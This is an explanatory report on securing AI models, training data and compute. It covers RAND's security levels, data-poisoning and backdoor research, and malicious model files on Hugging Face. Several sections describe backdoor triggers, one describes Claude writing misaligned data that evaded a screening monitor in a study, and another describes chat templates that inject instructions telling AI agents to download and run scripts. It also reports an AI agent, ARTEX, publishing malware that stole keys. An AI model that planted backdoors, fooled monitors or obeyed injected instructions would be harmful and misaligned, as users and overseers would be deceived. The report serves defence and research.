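# Cybersecurity of AI models, training data and compute, and the use of adaptive threat detection to protect them

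## What has to be protected in an AI system, and from whom?

AI security aims to stop people from stealing, altering or shutting down systems that learn from data, including their datasets, software, machines and finished models. Much of this is ordinary security work, since a stolen password or an unpatched server harms an AI company much as it harms a bank. But an AI company also has to protect its models' *weights*. In a large language model, these are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does its task well, and they determine most of its behaviour. People write the code of a conventional program and can read it, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by looking at its weights. Even so, anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

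### From raw data to a released model

A company that trains a language model begins by collecting text from crawls of the public web, from commercial vendors and from its own records. Programs then filter the text and remove duplicates, and for some kinds of training human annotators add labels, such as which of two answers is better. A tokenizer cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. The finished model needs the same tokenizer file to run, so that file must be protected too. The company already depends on outsiders at this stage. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a web crawl or a vendor's feed can change without a new version number, and the new content enters the dataset unnoticed unless the company recorded the state of the source when it collected the data.

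The code also has to be protected. The company writes some of it and takes far more from others as *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that usually depend on further packages. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects in production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages, and the total comes to about 392 million lines of code. A company is unlikely to read all of that. Many developers also start from a *pretrained model* that somebody else has trained, and adapt it with further training. A developer's *AI supply chain* is everything it takes from others in this way, including chips and rented cloud machines.

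Large-scale training needs a supercomputer or something close to one. The *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such systems as fundamental infrastructure for this training. Researchers submit jobs to a *job scheduler*, such as the widely used Slurm, which assigns each job to particular machines and starts it there. During the run, the training program saves *checkpoints*, copies of the current weights, so that the company does not lose the whole run in a crash. A checkpoint from late in the run is very nearly the finished model, so stealing one might be enough for a thief.

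After testing, the company copies the final weights to the servers that answer customers. The whole process, from data collection to release, is called the *training pipeline*. Records of users' questions and their ratings of the answers often become new training data. Copies of the weights also end up elsewhere. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit US research organisation RAND, considered five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, a public service, and installation on another organisation's premises.

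AI developers also have to protect the know-how behind a model, such as a better training method or a way of cleaning data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover this know-how. An insight of this kind may be in code, in a slide deck or in a researcher's head, and a short conversation can be enough to reveal it.

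### Three ways to lose an asset

Security specialists classify harm by which of three properties it violates. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read something, *integrity* means that nobody has altered it without permission, and *availability* means that it is there and working when its owner needs it.

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
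|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private or licensed material leaks | The model learns what an attacker chose | Training stops, perhaps with no backup to restore |
| Company code and outside packages | Private code exposes methods and flaws; public packages have no secret to lose | An attacker's code runs inside the pipeline | Builds and training jobs fail |
| Pretrained models | Little harm if the model was public | Hidden behaviour passes into the new model | The developer cannot repeat or extend its work |
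| Checkpoints | A thief gets a nearly finished model | Training resumes from tampered weights | A crash costs days or weeks of computing |
| Final weights | A thief can run the model without safeguards | Every user gets the altered model | The service goes down |
| Know-how | Rivals can build better models of their own | Wrong methods spoil later runs | Research slows |
| Cluster and scheduler | Other users' jobs and data come into view | An attacker's jobs run with other people's rights | All training halts |

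These losses differ in how easily the owner can notice and repair them. A halted cluster is obvious within minutes, and the owner can usually restart it. An altered dataset may go unnoticed until long after the model's release. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and no one can retrieve the copy.

That last point partly explains why weights get so much attention. RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on them. First, they are valuable because they embody all the data, computing and research that went into a model. The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas a thief needs little more than the computing power to run the weights, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. Second, weights are comparatively easy to defend because they fill terabytes and few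 people need to read the whole file, while an engineer can memorize a model's design and leave with it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that stolen weights give a thief an immediately usable capability, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief needs machines, data and engineers to apply that know-how, so the same secret is worth a great deal to a rival laboratory and perhaps nothing to a lone criminal.

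### The basic tools

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function computes it from a file of any size, and the
result always has the same length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing even one character produces a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, it is also impractical to make a second file with the same hash. A company that downloads a dataset can therefore check whether it matches the publisher's copy by computing its hash and comparing it with the one the publisher posted.

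An attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and its posted hash. A *digital signature* deals with this. The publisher uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The check confirms only this, so a bad file still passes if a thief signed it with the private key or if it was already bad when the publisher signed it.

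This scheme works less well for trained models than for ordinary software. A sceptic can often rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and check whether the hash matches, but training a model a second time will generally produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a matching hash gives no evidence of whether a checkpoint came from the procedure described in its signed record. The buyer largely has to trust a model's *provenance*, the record of where the file came from and how it was made.

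*Access control* covers the rules on who may read, change or run something, and the checks that people are who they claim to be. It usually follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each person and program only the permissions the work requires. Encryption adds protection because a thief who copies an encrypted file can't use it without the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends both for weights, with encryption in storage and in transit.

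*Network segmentation* divides a network into parts and controls the connections between them, so that a break-in to one part does not give access to the rest. In *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) describe a cluster as four zones. People log in through an access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. A computing zone runs the jobs, and a storage zone holds the data. A management zone contains the scheduler, configuration files and logs, and ordinary users cannot enter it directly. However, Guo and colleagues warn that full administrator rights on one computing machine may amount to the same rights in every zone, depending on how the staff have set up the system.

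*Logging* means recording what happened, including who logged in, which files they opened, which jobs ran and how much data left. It doesn't stop an attacker, but without it the owner may never learn of a theft or be able to tell whose account carried it out. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) adds accountability to the traditional three headings partly for this reason, as companies now give human permissions to AI agents that act with little supervision.

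Access control and segmentation prevent attacks, while logging detects them if someone or something examines the logs. A hash check can do either, depending on whether the system refuses a mismatched file or only reports it. Detection matters because preventive measures can fail and the better intruders are patient. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats (long campaigns by capable groups) last for years before anyone discovers them. Detection is still only useful if somebody can respond before the data is stolen.

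### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

How strong an AI system's security must be depends on who might attack it. RAND set out five "operational capacities" for attackers, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation | Example | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker | SL1: likely thwarts these attempts |
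| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone | SL2: likely thwarts most of these efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A disgruntled employee | SL3: likely thwarts these groups and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation | SL4: likely thwarts most of these operations |
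| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of these operations |

The resources define each category and the example only illustrates it, so a low-budget, untargeted attempt by a state agency does not count as OC5. OC4 attacks are not rare, since RAND says the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred a year.

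OC3 covers both insiders, such as an employee with a grudge, and criminal syndicates. The two have little in common, but RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. Since insiders fall under OC3, a company at SL2 has made no particular provision against its own staff, and RAND considered insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and the upper levels require much more redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The requirements for detection also increase. SL1 includes a log of access to the weights, SL3 adds automated *anomaly detection*, which flags departures from a learned baseline of normal activity, and SL4 requires hardware protection for the logs themselves. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

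All this rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore deserves more questions than a claim to have reached SL2, which has a fairly settled meaning. The original scale also measures only the protection of weights against theft. RAND deliberately left out other threats, such as the poisoning of training data, so a laboratory could in principle hold its weights at SL4 while outsiders tampered with its datasets.

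The scale dates from 2024. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced its definitions unchanged in July 2026, renaming the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and adding a parallel series, ISL1 to ISL5, for know-how. But attackers can now do more with a given budget. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking exercises they had earlier given to human participants, who had almost never solved the harder ones with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. In 2026 the agent program Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge.

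That is well inside the OC1 budget. The security levels are meant to protect against attackers with certain resources, and those resources now buy more skill, so a company that met SL2 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may no longer meet it. The result does not show that SL1 and SL2 no longer work, because the exercises used passive targets with no defender watching, and defenders have AI as well.

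### A dependence that runs both ways

A large cluster produces far more log entries than people can read, so companies use software to look for the suspicious ones. Much of that software learns from examples. *Adaptive threat detection* keeps learning what normal or hostile activity looks like as new activity arrives and as human analysts confirm or dismiss its alarms. It helps protect an AI system's data, weights and computing power, but it also consists of data (the logs), weights (what it learned from them) and computing power (the machines that run it), so it needs the same protection. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), treats securing AI and defending with AI as separate areas of work, which NIST draws as overlapping circles.

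A hypothetical case shows why they overlap. A small laboratory sends about 50 gigabytes a night from its storage servers to an outside backup. Its detector recalculates the normal figure each week from the previous week's logs and raises an alarm on any night that exceeds it by more than 20 percent. An intruder starts copying out a one-terabyte file of weights, increasing total outgoing traffic by only 15 percent a week so that no night triggers the alarm. By the sixth week, about 116 gigabytes are leaving every night, more than twice the legitimate amount, and the intruder has the whole file.

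The theft supplied data that the detector learned from, so each week's stealing raised the limit for the next, and the intruder never had to touch the detector's code. A fixed limit of 60 gigabytes would have caught the theft in its second week, but it would also have raised false alarms every night once the laboratory had more legitimate data to back up. The intruder could also have used a copy of the detector's weights to rehearse the theft in private until it raised no alarm, or taken control of the machine that ran the detector and switched it off.

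## How can training data be tampered with or stolen?

An attacker can mislead a language model much as the intruder misled the backup detector, by supplying some of the data it learns from. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds chosen examples to the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. The aim is often a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. The model works normally on other inputs.

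### How bad data gets in

Hundreds of early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was possible in practice and found two cheap ways to do it.

One way to tamper with training data is to buy expired web domains. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the pictures themselves would be expensive and might infringe copyright. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years later. If a domain's owner has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Far fewer may be enough. When Carlini and colleagues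 replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it, the model mislabelled the picture they had targeted in 60 percent of attempts. New lists can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought expired domains holding 0.1 percent of its images.

The researchers bought some of these domains and returned an error message to every request. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had actually carried out the attack. The one suspicious domain in the dataset they could check most closely belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

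The other way to tamper with training data is to edit web pages that are open to anyone. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but AI developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit the page just beforehand. The bad version would stay in that snapshot permanently, even after volunteers repaired the live page.

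Developers also get data from people they pay. Vendors hire specialists to write and grade answers, and a dishonest annotator, or an intruder in the vendor's systems, could change what the client receives. Somebody with write access to the developer's own storage, whether an employee or an intruder, has the easiest job of all, since they can add records after the filters have run. (A dataset can also carry code that attacks the computer loading it, as one did at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, but the target there is the machine and not what the model learns.)

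### How much poison is enough?

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training text. Some studies assumed an attacker had to control 0.1 percent of it, which would make bigger models safer because they train on more text. A model with 13 billion parameters (individual weights) might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Few attackers could get that much into a dataset unnoticed.

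Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption and found it wrong, at least for the simple backdoors they tried. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the text and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

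The backdoor was a crude one, meant to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained the trigger. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, by comparing the perplexity per token (how unpredictable the text was) of the model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough.

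The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the smallest model's share was more than twenty times as high. An attacker could plausibly tamper with a much larger share of training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's group that someone could tamper with up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a widely used training dataset.

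The pattern held in smaller experiments. A partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German when given a trigger, and its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it was trained on. The researchers also tested *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a general text predictor into a product. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made hardly any difference.

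The 250-document result does not establish that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. Making a model produce gibberish is of little use to an attacker, and more complicated behaviour may need more poisoned examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, in which developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. A fixed number of poisoned examples may also not be the right measure for every kind of data. In a 2023 experiment by Rando and Tramèr on human preference ratings, poisoning less than about 5 percent of the ratings failed to produce a backdoor that worked across all kinds of prompts.

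### Data that looks harmless

A gibberish document is easy to recognise, but two results from autumn 2026 concern data that is much harder for people or machines to spot.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's model Claude to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model *misaligned*, meaning that it would behave in harmful or deceptive ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor like those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

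The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor itself. An outsider would normally have to guess how the monitor worked, so the result doesn't show how often a real attack would get through. It does mean that a developer should guard its monitor about as carefully as its data. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models, and the monitor is only one of its defences.

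Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can produce a backdoor once somebody mixes clean data into it. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered anyone in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The copy they trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

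Longer training doesn't account for this, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues propose that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Each one combines a task (continuing a list of numbers) with a trigger (the name), so the model could link German to either. Training favours the task because it is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation contains no number lists to set the behaviour off. The clean lists rule out the task, leaving the name as the only one of the two that the model can link to German.

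They put this into a simple regression model. The share *L* of the behaviour that shows up in response to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, when the clean data is unrelated to the poison, to 1, when it is of exactly the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, and *a* is much the smaller. With the values they chose for illustration (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3 percent when there is no clean data. It rises to about 76 percent with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, but stays at 3 percent if the clean data is unrelated. Clarke and colleagues call this a simplified hypothesis, and it can't explain why one of their models learned the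 German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all.

The effect also appeared beyond number lists, in a small classifier of handwritten digits, where adding clean images raised the backdoor's success from 9.8 to 60.5 percent. A weaker effect appeared with misalignment, when the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at set tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. Trained on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 6.7 percent of the time when that instruction was present, against 4.3 percent before any fine-tuning. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the figure was 15.7 percent. All the language experiments used two small models and data that the researchers had built, and none covered training from scratch. Still, the results suggest that a developer who tests a purchased dataset by fine-tuning a model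 on it alone could miss a problem that would show up once clean data is added.

### Which defence stops which attack?

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives the fullest official advice. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Much of the advice concerns hashes and signatures. The agencies recommend that whoever compiles a list of web addresses record a hash of the item at each address, and that whoever downloads the items discard any whose hash no longer matches.

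A hash check would stop the expired-domain attack, because whoever compiled the list recorded the hash of the genuine picture, and the attacker's replacement wouldn't match it. But neither a hash nor a signature can be used to detect tampering that happened before it was created. Suppose an attacker edits a Wikipedia article at 14:00, the snapshot program copies it at 14:02 and a volunteer undoes the edit at 14:06. Wikipedia finishes the snapshot that evening and publishes its hash. Every developer who downloads the file will find that the hash matches, even though the file contains the attacker's version of the article.

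Even against expired domains, hashes have worked less well in practice than in theory. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in April 2022, five months after its release, about 175 million of its images had changed at least slightly. They investigated a few thousand of the domains hosting the changed images and found nothing malicious. A strict hash check would have discarded all the changed images, more than two in five of the dataset. The related LAION-5B dataset came with hashes, but they covered only the text of the web addresses and captions, not the images. Two older datasets had proper hashes, but almost none of the download tools checked them. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the recommended checks, though several large datasets released later have none.

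Developers can protect a Wikipedia snapshot by collecting articles in random order, so that an attacker can't tell when to make an edit, and by holding back recent edits until volunteers have had time to review them and remove most vandalism. Both measures depend on volunteers noticing the edit, and a subtle one may survive for months. A raw crawl of the web has no volunteers reviewing it and no original version to hash. The NSA suggests accepting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different sites. That might work for captions, but most worthwhile prose appears in only one place, so a developer who applied the rule to text would lose most of the web.

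Once the data is in the developer's own storage, signatures become much more useful. The agencies recommend a database that people can add to but not overwrite, in which whoever makes a change signs it. The training program checks the database's certificate before every run and stops if the check fails. This should prevent an intruder from editing records unnoticed. It won't stop an employee who has permission to add data from adding poisoned data, but the entry will carry that employee's signature. Access logs rarely reveal poisoned data by themselves, but once something else has raised suspicion, investigators can use them to find what else the same person changed or copied.

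Unlike these measures, filters examine the content of the data, and they are the only one of these defences that could catch poison already in the data when the developer collected it. A simple statistical filter, which looks for text unlike the rest, would probably have caught Souly's gibberish documents. A language model that reads each example can catch subtler problems, such as an answer that helps with a crime. Neither would catch Clarke's number lists, because no individual list contains anything to detect.

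Filtering can also fail when nobody is attacking. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), an informal report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines unwanted behaviors that a model picks up when it is fine-tuned on answers from an earlier "teacher" model. These included confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, blackmail. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples pass on the behavior after filtering.

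One response is to judge the dataset as a whole. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether a fine-tuning dataset will make a model misaligned, and uses the prediction to help choose which rows to remove. This seems like the right direction, but the program still flags each row based on what a model would learn from many rows like it. In most of Clarke's experiments, the model learned almost nothing from many rows like the poisoned ones until the clean rows were added.

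The agencies also advise adding more clean data when there are few poisoned examples, so that it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. Later research makes this hard to rely on. In Souly's experiments, twenty times more clean text did not weaken the effect of just 250 poisoned documents. In Clarke's, clean data made things worse. Dilution sometimes works, though. Clarke and colleagues cite a study in which taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased source nearly eliminated a trait that models pass on through unrelated text. But a developer who doesn't know what the poison is can't know whether dilution will work.

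The remaining option is to test the finished model, which in principle covers every route the data could have taken, but the trigger is hard to find. Souly's fine-tuned models behaved normally even when the prompt contained a phrase that closely resembled it. Clarke's cheating experiment was a little more encouraging, because an instruction that resembled the original still drew out misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time, roughly double the untrained model's rate. Testers therefore have some chance of finding a backdoor with a broad trigger, but very little if the trigger is one exact phrase. They also need to test a model trained on the full mixture of data, as the suspect part alone may appear harmless.

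Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing anything that could serve as a trigger. Data from different suppliers often has its own templates or tags, which a developer could standardise before mixing the data. When the researchers removed the names from their number lists, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. They have not yet tested this as a defence, and it would not remove a trigger an attacker had written into ordinary sentences.

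### Stealing a dataset

A thief who only wants to copy training data doesn't have to get anything past a filter or a hash check, and the weak point may well be a supplier. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields from medicine to literature to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). In spring 2026, Mercor suffered a breach that affected all three customers.

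The most reliable account of what happened is Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the experts it employs. An intruder got in through malware that somebody had inserted into LiteLLM, widely used open-source software, and had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March. Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly, but the intruder downloaded data, including experts' personal information. By late April the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026).

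The theft of data from Mercor, a training-data vendor, is confirmed, but it is much less clear whether the intruder also took its customers' training data. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) described the theft of training methods as a fact. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* more cautiously reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI had not stopped its projects but was investigating whether the breach had affected its proprietary training data. Mercor's letter covers only personal information, but such a letter wouldn't normally discuss customers' datasets, so the omission doesn't show whether any were taken.

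The customers in this case also had to rely largely on somebody else's logs. An AI company can encrypt its own storage and record every access to it, but once a vendor has the data, the company's best protection is for the vendor to hold as little of it as possible. The NSA recommends replacing personal details with realistic substitutes and securely erasing drives before reusing them. Even then, an attacker can steal data without access to the files through model inversion, which involves studying a trained model's answers to work out what was in its training data.

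## How do malicious packages and model files enter a training pipeline?

Mercor's intruder got in through LiteLLM, a package the company already used. Every AI developer takes the same kind of risk, because its engineers constantly install outside software and download outside models, and both can run code on the machine that receives them. Most engineers expect this of software but are less likely to expect it of a model, which is supposed to be a large file of numbers.

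### Why loading a model can run code

Python, the language of most AI software, can save data in a format called *pickle*. A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding the saved data. Some of its instructions name a function and supply its inputs, and another calls the function. In an ordinary model file, these functions create arrays and fill them with weights. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that passes commands to the operating system, and the victim's machine will run the attacker's command while loading the file. The model may still work afterwards, giving the victim no reason to suspect anything.

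Scanners search pickle files for dangerous functions, but they miss some. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, apparently because they did not recognise one of them as a pickle file. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has applied a stricter defence by default, calling only functions on an approved list while it loads a file.

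A model's *repository*, the folder of files its publisher shares, can also contain Python code. A new model design often needs code that the standard loading library, Transformers, doesn't yet include. The publisher adds this code to the repository, and a configuration file specifies which Python files to use. Transformers runs them only if the user has switched on the `trust_remote_code` option. Some legitimate models won't load without it, so people get used to switching it on.

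An attacker can also supply a malicious script and rely on people to run it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The repository included a loading script that downloaded information-stealing malware onto Windows machines. It was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads by the time the site removed it in May 2026.

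*GGUF* is a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file stores the weights as plain numbers, but it also contains a *chat template*, which turns a conversation into the exact text that the model receives, for example by marking where the user's turn begins. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a small programming language, so a template can include conditional rules, such as adding a sentence whenever the user's message contains a certain word.

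The security company Palo Alto Networks warns in *PAIT GGUF 101* that a malicious template in a model file may be able to run code on the computer if a program processes it outside a sandbox (a restricted environment). Even inside a sandbox, the template can add instructions to the prompt without the user seeing them. This gives an attacker a backdoor without any poisoned training data. Such a backdoor is easier to find than one in the model's weights, since anyone who reads the template can spot the added condition. But as Pillar Security points out in *From discovery to large scale validation*, people don't yet treat templates as code that needs a security check.

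The *safetensors* format solves the pickle problem. A safetensors file begins with a list of the arrays it contains, giving each one's name, shape, number type and position in the file, and the rest is the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so opening the file can't run an attacker's code unless the loading software has a bug. However, the format protects only the weights file, and the same repository can still contain malicious Python code or a malicious chat template. Safetensors also doesn't help against a backdoor trained into the weights, because those weights are as valid as any others.

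### How common are malicious models?

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the scan found five malicious models, about one per 650,000 repositories, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the five came from an account called Mir2k and made up most of the downloads. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people were expecting, and the other two contained "uncensored" models. Each model file had a Windows program attached after the weights, in a part of the file that the software for running models does not read. The program could steal passwords and let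 the attacker control the computer remotely.

On 26 November, the attacker replaced the original, clean chat templates with versions that made the model begin every answer with a line of code. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell, the Windows command tool, would extract the hidden program and start it. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier had the hidden program but not the template that led users to run it. The 2,428 downloads may therefore have led to far fewer infections, although Düzgün's title uses the word "victims".

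The other three models, identical copies from an account called timdedid, targeted AI agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. This works only if the user has given the agent permission to run commands. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners flagged none of the files.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files still available that day on Ollama, another site for sharing models. KIberblick identified the file without downloading the model, by matching its hash to the one Düzgün had published.

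The scan counted one kind of attack on one day. It analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and all five models it found were GGUF files. It couldn't include anything that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter, which had more than 80 times as many downloads as the five models combined. A scan of the templates a day earlier would have found nothing wrong with Mir2k's models, although a check for data after the weights could still have caught the hidden program.

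The scan also came two days too late for a case that the security company JFrog described the same month and that ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. On 24 November, an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, published a fake Llama model that used three of the methods above. Its configuration file pointed to malicious Python code, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to escape its sandbox. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model and uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. It also ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after publication and uploaded the agent's keys.

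PyTorch's newer default setting blocks the two pickle files, and Transformers' sandbox blocks the template, but neither would have stopped the agent's next attempt. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, only the configuration file and the malicious Python code. There was no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. JFrog followed only one account, so the case doesn't show how many others there are.

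*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged as unsafe. It found 3,757 of them, or 22.1 percent, in more than 5,000 projects. The flagged models were also the base for 419 fine-tuned models and appeared in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. One small text classifier with over 655,000 downloads appeared in 449 projects.

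The researchers analysed how 817 of the projects used these models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included checking where a model came from. Developers often switched off security settings or relied on permissive defaults.

The study is better evidence of how little developers check than of how many attackers there are. Protect AI's database lists files that could run code when somebody loads them, and a careless publisher can produce such a file as easily as a criminal can, so 16,977 is not a count of attacks. A model's name in a project also doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. However, the search missed private code and any program that reads the model's name from somewhere else while it runs.

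The figures for public models probably understate the danger to a company that trains large models, and give a slightly wrong idea of where it lies. Both sets of malware in Düzgün's scan were for Windows, while training clusters almost always run Linux, so the malware would be more likely to reach an engineer's laptop and, through it, the engineer's passwords for the cluster. An attacker who wants to reach many AI companies at once would also do better to take over a package those companies already trust than to publish an obscure model.

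### How an attacker took over LiteLLM's releases

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to models from many companies through one interface. It often stores the access keys for all of them, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers compromised it in March 2026, in an attack that reached Mercor, and again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's own account of the October attack and corrects several statements the company had made earlier.

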